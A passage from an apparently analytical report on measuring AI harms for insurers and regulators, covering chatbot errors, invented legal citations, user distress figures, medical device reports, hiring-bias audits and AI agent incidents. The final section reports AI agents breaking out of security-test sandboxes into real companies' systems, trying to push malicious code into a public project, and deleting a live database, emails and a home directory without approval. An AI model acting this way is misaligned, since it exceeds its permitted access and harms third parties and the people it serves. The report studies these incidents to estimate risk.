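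The mistake reached the public record only because Moffatt was persistent. Moffatt had saved a screenshot, declined a C$200 coupon, exchanged emails with the airline for months and then brought the case without a lawyer. Another customer given the same wrong answer could have given up at any of these points. An airline employee had already admitted in writing that the chatbot used "misleading words", and said the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. Air Canada could presumably have searched its logs for everyone who got the same answer and checked how many then bought tickets. That would have shown how often this wrong answer led to harm.

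The error in the well-known Air Canada case also may not have come from a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been an older scripted program. If so, the case is poor evidence of how often current AI makes mistakes, though it is still good evidence about who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes.

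### Invented citations in court

Court rulings provide a longer record. Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents that cite nonexistent cases, and judges have described the consequences in public rulings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected these rulings since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 on November 23, 2026.

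A case enters the database in four steps:

1. Somebody files a document with invented material, usually a fake citation.
2. The judge or the other side notices.
3. The court discusses the matter in a decision, in more than a passing reference, and finds or implies that the party relied on invented material.
4. Charlotin finds the decision through tips, targeted searches or automated extraction.

Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and notes that the database doesn't track all fake citations. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

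Totals also depend on which cases a list includes. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 entries for the United Kingdom but includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. In one of them, which involved no fake citation, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

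The overlap between two lists of the same kind of event can sometimes be used to estimate how many events both lists miss. If one list has 100 rulings, another has 60, and 40 appear on both, the first list contains two-thirds of the second, which suggests a total of about 150 rulings. The method assumes that the compilers worked independently. Here they search the same published judgments and probably share tips, so the estimate would be too low. It would also cover only rulings, leaving out every fake citation that nobody noticed.

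#### Whether the problem is shrinking

Robert reports that Charlotin's count for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. *Commit or Abstain?*, published a month earlier, describes the cases as still growing, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found year-to-year growth among more than 1,000 filings. The quarterly decline is compatible with yearly growth because the 2026 count already totals 1,390, more than all earlier years combined.

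Late entries make the recent fall look steeper than it is. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23 but listed only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The third-quarter figure may still be rising.

If the fall is real, the rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the count, because more lawyers now use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But judges may also have stopped writing about a familiar problem, which would lower the count even if the filings had not changed.

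#### What the mistakes cost

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted the American entries. Of 1,492, 885 involved people representing themselves, who have no professional insurer to send a claim to. The 587 entries that involved a lawyer break down as follows:

| Consequence for US entries involving a lawyer | Entries | Share of 587 |
|---|---|---|
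| Professional sanction | 116 | 20% |
| Any dollar figure above $1 | 158 | 27% |
| $5,000 or more | 69 | 12% |

The median dollar figure was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. An insurer needs the mean, and the largest figure alone raises it by about $700. The figures also mix fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees, and an insurer may cover one but not the other.

They leave out losses to the client, which could be larger. A client whose lawyer filed fake citations may or may not lose the case. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win anyway because they are right on the merits. So even for this well-documented mistake, the number of harmful outcomes per error depends on who decides what counts as harm.

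#### Finding a denominator

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That may be right, but nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings, so the rate is unknown. Filings don't usually state whether the author used AI, and Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Only 117 of the 587 entries name the AI tool.

As with payment fraud, an insurer of lawyers can use the total number of lawyers as its exposure, without knowing which of them used AI. The United States has roughly 1.3 million lawyers. The 361 entries involving lawyers from January to early October 2026 come to about 0.36 per 1,000 lawyers per year. The random error in this rate is only 5%, but the rate covers published rulings, and the rate of claims could be higher or lower.

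A better estimate is possible because a fake citation is unusually easy to define by whether the cited case exists. A court or researcher could draw a random sample of filings and check every citation. If 20 out of 10,000 filings contained an invented case, the rate would be 2 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.1. A second sample from before 2022 would show how often lawyers cited nonexistent cases without AI.

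Software could do much of the checking, but people would have to confirm the results. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, was 55.0%. This implies that only about 41% of the errors it reported were real. Errors are presumably rarer in real filings, so that share would be lower there.

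### Signs of distress among users

Psychological harm needs separate treatment because the chatbot's answer may contain no factual error, and because the user may have been in danger before the conversation began. The main public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many of ChatGPT's users show certain signs in a given week:

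| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and cautions that later ones may not be comparable because its definitions and methods will change. A rise or fall in a later figure would therefore need checking before anyone treated it as a trend.

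The shares are so small that even a low rate of false alarms could distort them. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose that 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and that the detection system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those would be mistakes. The system would also flag 0.15% if the true share were 0.25% and it caught 60% of real cases with no false alarms. OpenAI gives neither error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

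A weekly share also doesn't determine how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, but about 7.5% if a random set of users showed them each week.

OpenAI also reports that, after its October 2025 update, about 65% fewer responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards. It didn't publish the rate before or after the update, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, 9% of the new model's responses fell short, compared with 23% before. But the company chose those conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that such error rates don't represent ordinary use. The standard is also uncertain, because clinicians who rated the same responses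 agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

#### Why these figures are not a rate of harm

The 0.15% are people who talked about suicide with a chatbot, which may have made some of them safer and others less safe. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot every week and die by suicide at roughly the American rate, 14 per 100,000 a year. About 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have discussed suicide with it first. To estimate the harm caused, an analyst needs to know how many would have died without the chatbot, or with a safer one.

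People who don't use chatbots are a poor comparison group for those who do. The two groups differ in age and habits, and someone in distress may turn to a chatbot because of the distress, which would make the chatbot look dangerous even if it were harmless. Comparing a person's weeks of heavy use with the same person's weeks of light use removes differences between people, but distress may still cause both the heavy use and the harm.

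Random assignment solves this problem. A company that introduces a new safeguard could give it first to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare outcomes in the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in suicides at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 1,650 suicides, which at the American rate means following about 12 million people per group for a year. Only the largest developers have that many users, and they would also have to link accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems. Emergency treatment for self-harm is more common than suicide, so a trial that measured it would need fewer people.

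Such a trial would show how much harm the safeguard prevents, but not the effect of chatbot use itself. Measuring that would require randomly offering access to people who don't yet have it, which is feasible for a small trial with mood questionnaires but hardly for one that counts deaths.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Some families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that a chatbot caused a relative's death. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. Trout and colleagues cite the progression from refund disputes to wrongful-death suits as a sign that the worst losses are getting worse. That is a reasonable reading, since there were no such severe claims before. But we can't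 tell from the suits how often chatbots contribute to deaths.

A family can sue only if it finds the conversations, suspects the chatbot and gets a lawyer to take the case. Publicity about one suit makes all three steps more likely for the next family. Totals for all generative AI lawsuits are even less informative about deaths, because they include copyright and other disputes. When a case settles confidentially, outsiders learn nothing about its severity.

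Payments can also be a poor measure of harm because a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose that a chatbot raised suicides among its 100 million users by 10%, from 14,000 a year to 15,400. It would have caused 1,400 of those deaths, or only one in 11, so no family could win on the statistics alone. Families with damning conversation logs might still win, including some whose relative would have died without the chatbot. An insurer of AI developers has to estimate payments, while a regulator wants to know how many deaths the chatbot caused, and either number could change without the other.

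### What private logs could add

Companies that run chatbots can measure the missing links for ordinary customer service, because they hold both the conversations and the accounts. Take the retailer again. Suppose its staff review 100,000 answers and find 5,000 wrong, and then check which customers demanded money back within 90 days:

| Answer | Customers | Demanded money back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
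| Right | 95,000 | 190 | 0.2% |
| Wrong | 5,000 | 60 | 1.2% |

Had the 5,000 customers given wrong answers demanded money back at the same rate as those given right answers, 10 would have done so. The wrong answers caused the other 50 demands, or 1 per 100 wrong answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3. The retailer's initial range was 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20. The retailer can get the third factor, the amount it paid those customers, from its ledger. One precaution is to compare right and wrong answers to the same type of question, since a chatbot may make more mistakes about returns, and customers who ask about returns are more likely to want their money back in any case. The estimate would still leave out customers who lost money and never complained, but they matter less to the retailer's insurer than to a regulator.

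With data like these, a chatbot that answers a narrow range of questions for one large company can meet the first four of the five conditions. The fifth is harder, because a chatbot may repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks, so the 50 extra demands could come from only three misstated policies. The retailer would also have to repeat the review after every update. (Some insurers avoid the last two links by selling policies that pay when a model performs worse than promised.)

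Invented citations could also meet the conditions for an insurer that covers many lawyers and records every claim involving such a citation. General-purpose chatbots don't meet them, because users ask about everything and developers rarely learn what users did with the answers. Developers could still supply much better exposure figures. In response to the study of voting answers, Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week of September. Similar counts of tax, medical or legal questions would let analysts weight test results by what people actually ask. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers and model developers cooperate to track how much each policyholder uses AI, which would give a better unit of exposure than the policy-year.

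Chatbot logs contain warnings of violence and self-harm but usually not the outcomes. The AI Incident Database has an entry on a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the suspect's conversations about gun violence, and the company had reviewed them and banned the account. It didn't alert the police until after the attack because, it said, the conversations had not indicated a credible and imminent threat. To estimate how much risk such a flag indicates, an analyst would need to know how many accounts OpenAI flagged for similar reasons and how many of their owners later hurt someone. OpenAI can count the accounts, but finding out what their owners did would require police or medical records.

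## Medical AI and automated decisions about people

Hospitals have medical records that chatbot developers lack, so they can find out what happened to patients after software read their scans. Employers can look up which people their software ranked low. Both kinds of AI are widely used, but few incidents are recorded because the people harmed can seldom tell that anything went wrong.

### How a device problem reaches the FDA

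The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describe who has to report and when. In outline, a report takes this route:

1. A doctor, patient or technician notices a problem and connects it with the device.
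2. That person tells the manufacturer or the hospital, or files a voluntary report.
3. The manufacturer decides whether the law requires a report. It does if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again.
4. The manufacturer files the report as a death, an injury or a malfunction. It normally has 30 days, but only 5 if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

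Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. By comparison, a single type of heart catheter drew 6,930 reports in 29 months, according to *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*. Catheters are riskier than most diagnostic software, but their failures are also easier to notice because they tend to happen in front of a surgical team.

Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues caution that the manufacturers of these products may simply be more diligent about reporting. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found reports concentrated in a few products when they studied a different list of devices. All 489 reports concerned 36 of the 691 devices.

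The other devices may still be unsafe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices on European regulators' websites and found nothing about 826 of 903 devices. But manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study.

### Few reports identify an AI fault

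Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarizes an earlier study of 266 reports, 82% of which involved trouble acquiring the data the AI needed. Another 11%, or about 29 reports over six years, involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithms.

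Even a report of a death or injury may have nothing to do with AI. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' data involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, software that analyzes blood flow in the heart gave a hospital patient a negative result. The patient then developed serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result was wrong. The manufacturer filed an injury report but, after investigating, attributed the error to a human analyst.

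The opposite mistake is also possible, because AI can be hard to notice inside a larger machine. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* finds that 399 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list are imaging systems such as scanners and X-ray machines. AI in these systems typically does jobs like removing noise from the picture. A radiologist who misses a tumor because the software smoothed it away would have no reason to suspect the software.

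### Why the reports don't give a rate

MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. Reuters describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. The FDA had received 8 reports about the system by then and received at least 100 more by November 2025, about nine times as many per year. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation didn't change. Lawsuits and publicity may have prompted some of the reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The current owner argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. If it published the number of operations before and after the change, others could test whether the risk rose.

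Some researchers use time as a substitute for usage. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) divides each manufacturer's number of reports about clot-removing catheters by the number of years those reports span. It treats the results as rankings, not as the probability of a complication, but even the rankings depend partly on how widely surgeons use each catheter.

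Usage figures wouldn't be enough to estimate the risk of diagnostic software, because a missed diagnosis may never enter the database. If software wrongly clears a scan and a tumor appears a year later, the doctor who treats it may not look at the old scan. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* adds that staff often don't know how to report device problems, or work in places where people don't usually report them.

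These losses compound. Suppose a program misses 500 tumors a year, and doctors go back to the original scan in a tenth of the cases, suspect the software in a fifth of those, and report half of their suspicions. The FDA would receive five reports a year.

Some errors exist only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the program may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, which no report on a single patient could reveal.

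### Trials and registries count the patients

A prospective study follows a known group of patients, so it has a denominator from the start. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) conclude that no prospective estimate exists for harm from medical AI in general, but they describe two studies of a language model that advised clinicians in Kenya.

In the first study, reviewers examined 1,469 consultations at 16 clinics. They judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%, with a 95% interval of about 6.5% to 9.2%). Clinicians let 67 of the 115 into the final notes. In another 118 consultations, the reviewers found that an existing risk had been fully removed. The second study, a randomized trial with 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious adverse events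 that the researchers attributed to the model.

An insurer that priced cover from the 7.8% would therefore be pricing the risk of bad advice, not of injury. The trial comes closer to what an insurer needs, and random assignment avoids the attribution problem, but the trial was small for estimating rare harms. If about half the patients were in the AI group, the rule of three puts the upper limit for serious events at roughly 1 in 1,600, or about 600 per million consultations. The true limit is higher because the researchers randomized patients in clusters rather than individually.

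Such trials are also scarce. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which 19 were prospective randomized trials using real patient data. Lin and colleagues found that applicants seeking clearance had cited a randomized trial for only 6 of the 691 devices studied.

A registry is cheaper per patient. It enrolls everyone who receives a particular treatment or device and records what happens to them, usually for years. This provides a denominator, but registries can still miss events. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* (2019) argues that registries and voluntary reports both give incomplete information about how devices perform. It used machine learning to read doctors' notes and found over six times as much evidence of repeat surgery as the hospitals' structured codes contained.

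A registry for medical AI could record each scan, the software version and its output, then link them to later diagnoses. Suppose the software and the radiologist both missed 60 cancers in 100,000 screening scans. The rate is 6 per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6 to 7.7. If radiologists working without AI missed 80 cancers in another 100,000 similar scans, AI may have prevented 20 misses, though a difference that size could also be chance. A regulator would want to know about this difference, while an insurer would also care about the 60 missed cancers because any of those patients might sue.

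The registry would need updating as the software and the patients change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that 44.9% of the radiology devices in one analysis had received new software versions. They also describe a model that produced more false alarms over time while in use across the US veterans' health system.

### What a refused applicant can't see

Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe another harm that no incident report would have revealed. An algorithm that allocated extra care used patients' past spending to measure need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. A patient who didn't get extra care would have had nothing to report. Researchers found the bias by comparing groups.

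Job applicants are in the same position. Many large employers use Workday's recruiting software, which has some AI features that compare applicants with a job. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers. About 7.6% of applications led to an offer, so applicants should expect most applications to be rejected with or without discrimination.

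Even a long run of rejections proves little. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in February 2023, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none. If every application had a 7.6% chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But chances vary between people and jobs, and at 2% per application, 13% of people would fail every time. Mobley can't work out which chance is closer to his without seeing other people's applications.

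Applicants may not be able to see their own data either. Job seekers suing Eightfold, another hiring platform, allege that it evaluated them with information they could not see or dispute (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*).

### Measuring disparity with an audit

An employer has data on the outcomes of all its applicants, which each applicant lacks. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply to a company in a year, and its software advances 1,000 of the men and 700 of the women to an interview. The selection rates are 20% and 14%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.76. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

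If the software had advanced women at the same rate as men, 300 more women would have had an interview, or 60 per 1,000 who applied. The audit can be used to estimate this loss without any complaints, but not to identify the 300 among the 4,300 women the software rejected. Each rejected woman could say only that she had about a 7% chance of being one of them.

The audit also has to compare like with like. The same totals could arise from two jobs with very different selection rates:

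| | Men: applied | Men: advanced | Women: applied | Women: advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 2,500 | 750 (30%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| Job B | 2,500 | 250 (10%) | 4,000 | 400 (10%) |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 5,000 | 700 (14%) |

Within each job, men and women do equally well. The gap in the totals appears because more women applied for the job that was harder to get. If a gap remained within each job, the auditor would still have to separate the software's effect from other causes, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

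New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so they wouldn't detect the age discrimination that Mobley's fellow plaintiffs allege.

Audits suit some other decisions better than hiring. Eligibility for a public benefit usually has a correct answer under the rules, so an agency can recheck a random sample. If caseworkers review 1,000 automated refusals and find 50 wrong, the error rate is 5%, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. US mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race and sex, but the law generally bars lenders from asking about them for other consumer loans. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Policing is the hardest case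 because, as Babic and colleagues note, analysts can observe arrests but not offenses. If software sends more officers to one district, they will make more arrests there, and the software will look accurate.

### One lawsuit, 15,000 people

Audits can estimate how often a disparity occurs, but an insurer also needs to know what it will cost, which depends heavily on how courts group the people affected. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue Mobley's age claim against Workday together, though each person has to opt in. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period,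 and speculated that the collective could include "hundreds of millions" of people.

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action against Workday over its AI hiring software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective. Workday also opposed a separate request to certify nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability, which it says would cover millions of applicants. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

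As an invented example, suppose each of the 15,000 would receive $20,000 if the claim succeeded. If Lin broke up the collective, 2% might sue alone, since few would find a lawyer for a claim that size.

| | Collective stays together | Collective breaks up |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 1 | 300 |
| Average payment per lawsuit | $300 million | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $300 million | $6 million |

There would be 300 times as many lawsuits, but their total cost would be 98% lower, even though the software would have treated the applicants identically in both cases. An actuary with records of 300 individual claims would have an accurate average for that kind of claim, but no warning of a collective action that costs 50 times as much as all of them together. If Lin certified classes of millions, the number of people with a claim could grow more than another hundredfold. Hiring claims can therefore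 have the same heavy tail as other severe losses.

The claims aren't independent either. Lin wrote that the members' claims "rise and fall together" on the central questions of how the software works and whether it disadvantages older people. For estimating how often hiring software discriminates, 15,000 people with the same claim against one vendor are closer to one event than to 15,000.

Workday also disputes how many of the 15,000 its AI scored. It argues that there is no evidence the AI scored the overwhelming majority, because each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. By its account, 112 of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had done so, and applicants reported rejection or silence both from those employers and from the rest. That comparison is weak evidence, since most applicants everywhere get rejection or silence. Selection rates by age would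 be more useful, but Workday says the plaintiffs' expert couldn't calculate them because the data the parties exchanged don't include age.

### What each class would need

| Condition | Medical AI | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A defined event | A diagnosis that the software missed and a later test confirmed | A gap in selection rates between comparable applicants, or a decision that breaks the rules |
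| Near-complete counting | Follow-up of every patient, or of a random sample | A record of every decision, with the applicant's age, sex and race |
| A measured exposure | Scans or consultations, by software version | Applications that the AI scored, not all applications received |
| Enough events | Data pooled across many hospitals | Audits of many employers and vendors |
| Stable, independent losses | A new estimate after each major update | Vendors whose models fail separately, and settled law on who pays |

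Among medical uses, cancer screening is probably the closest to having enough incident data to estimate risk from frequencies, because the software performs a single task, hospitals perform many scans, and a later diagnosis often shows whether the software's result was right. Treatment advice is further from that point because doctors can disagree about whether the advice was harmful.

For automated decisions, regular audits could meet the first four conditions wherever the organization is allowed to record who its applicants are. A regulator could then estimate how often disparities occur, but an insurer would still lack a stable record of payments. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defense to discrimination claims, so older claims there may understate what employers will now pay. Lawsuits are also slow to produce data.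 Mobley's case will be four years old by the hearing in March 2027, and the court will still be deciding how many people are in it.

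## AI agents and rare, shared failures

Developers of AI agents can search their agents' logs for harm that nobody reported, as hospitals and employers can with their own records. In 2026 some developers did this and published the results, which showed few harmful events, all in conditions unlike ordinary use. Insurers have even less evidence about faults in a shared model. Such a fault could harm thousands of firms at once and may have no precedent.

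### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own logs and reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during security exercises (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

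Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes it to a configuration error. In September, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported Google's confirmation that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. The public knows how many companies were affected in the Google and Meta incidents, but not how many comparable test runs took place. Google's three companies could mean three break-ins in a hundred runs or three in a million. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective, which could include its number of test runs.

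Anthropic did publish a run count, and so did the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found a different problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm. The published figures give three very different rates:

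| Search | Event | Runs with the event | Exposure | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Claude entered a real organization's systems | 6 | 141,006 security-test runs | 43 |
| Anthropic, wider search | Same | 7 | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.015 |
| AISI | An agent took unsanctioned action online | 10 | 122 runs of a security challenge | 82,000 |

The highest rate is more than five million times the lowest. Random error explains little of this difference, since the 95% interval is about 16 to 93 per million for Anthropic's first rate and about 4% to 15% of runs for AISI's. AISI counted attempts as well as successes and had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's wider search included many transcripts unrelated to security.

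None of the three is a rate for ordinary business use, because the testers had told the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that normally accompany the models. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, while AISI says it can't yet tell how likely it is in other settings. An insurer covering a travel-booking agent can't derive a claim rate from either statement.

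The counts were also hard to complete. Anthropic missed a batch of transcripts in its first search and found a fourth incident when it examined them in August. The two affected organizations it had reached by July hadn't noticed the activity, so neither news reports nor insurance claims would have revealed it.

The events aren't independent either. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent and both models were equally likely to act out of bounds, a gap at least this large in Sol's favor would occur only about 2% of the time. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so some of the nine runs may have had a common cause. Comparisons between developers have the same problem because one testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at Google, OpenAI,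 Anthropic and Meta (Willison, 2026).

New versions of a model can also change the failure rate quickly. When Anthropic simulated part of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

A search that finds no incidents is equally hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it covered. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after an initial scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its tests. If METR had scanned 10,000 runs and its true rate was Anthropic's 43 per million, it would still have had a 65% chance of finding nothing. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 70,000 runs without an incident.

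### Losses from agents at work

Outside security tests, agents have destroyed data that people needed. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines nine reported incidents. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Another agent deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She thought the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarized their conversation. A third agent wiped a user's home directory.

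Even the count of such events depends on how the agent works. If an agent deletes emails with a dedicated tool, its log can show each unapproved deletion. If it uses a general command line, the log may show only one unapproved command, even when that command deleted hundreds of emails. Insurers could therefore record the same loss as hundreds of incidents or as one.

The most detailed public collection comes from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They gathered 602 candidate events from 17 types of source, merged duplicates and kept 487 records. Real harm occurred in 184 of them, but the share depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

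| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 336 records where a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. This share depends on which events get recorded, so it isn't the chance that an agent causes harm. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would drop to 19% without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the ten websites that contributed the most records raises the share from 24% to 40%.

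Requiring AI agents to get a person's approval may well prevent harm, but an underwriter can't tell how much from the registry. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and in 8% of those about agents that need approval. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this difference as an effect of autonomy. The approval group contains only two records from the two categories in which harm is common, while the autonomous group contains 33.

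Kumar and colleagues left amounts of money out of their analysis because they were missing so often. No public count of mistaken payments by agents appears to exist either, although payment companies could produce one. If agents made 2 million payments and customers reversed 30 as mistaken, the rate would be 15 per million, with an interval from about 10 to 21. For a narrow task like this, data are missing more because companies don't disclose them than because mistakes are rare.

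### Pricing a task from its log

Insurers could also try to price each task from what the agent does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes a method that uses the agent's trace, meaning the log of its messages and actions:

1. Software sorts each step into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying.
2. Each step gets a risk score based on how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the step occurred and how clearly the log could tie a loss to it. Irreversibility multiplies the total, so a step that only reads a file scores zero.
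3. The scores combine into a session score R, and a formula converts R into a probability of failure.
4. Multiplying that probability by the money at stake gives an expected loss, before adjustments for the policy's terms.

In one worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten steps score zero, and the change to the database accounts for most of the risk. The session score is 0.29, and the formula gives

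probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6 × 0.29 − 3))) ≈ 0.22.

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Adding a margin for expenses and severe losses brings the premium to $12,324.

An insurer can learn a great deal from the log about what the agent could damage, but the probability depends on the constants 6 and −3. These are defaults, which the researchers propose to adjust as task failures, near misses and claims accumulate. If the second constant were −5, the probability would fall to 3.7% and the expected loss to about $1,080. Without claims, an insurer can't tell whether −3 or −5 is more accurate.

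The paper uses 10,037 cyber incidents from the VERIS Community Database to check that its categories cover the ways firms lose money, and 31 other public cases to set the scale of losses in dollars. It doesn't estimate a claim rate from either set. A collection of breaches leaves out the tasks that ended without a loss, so it has no denominator. Kumar and colleagues add that disclosure laws skew which breaches enter the VERIS database.

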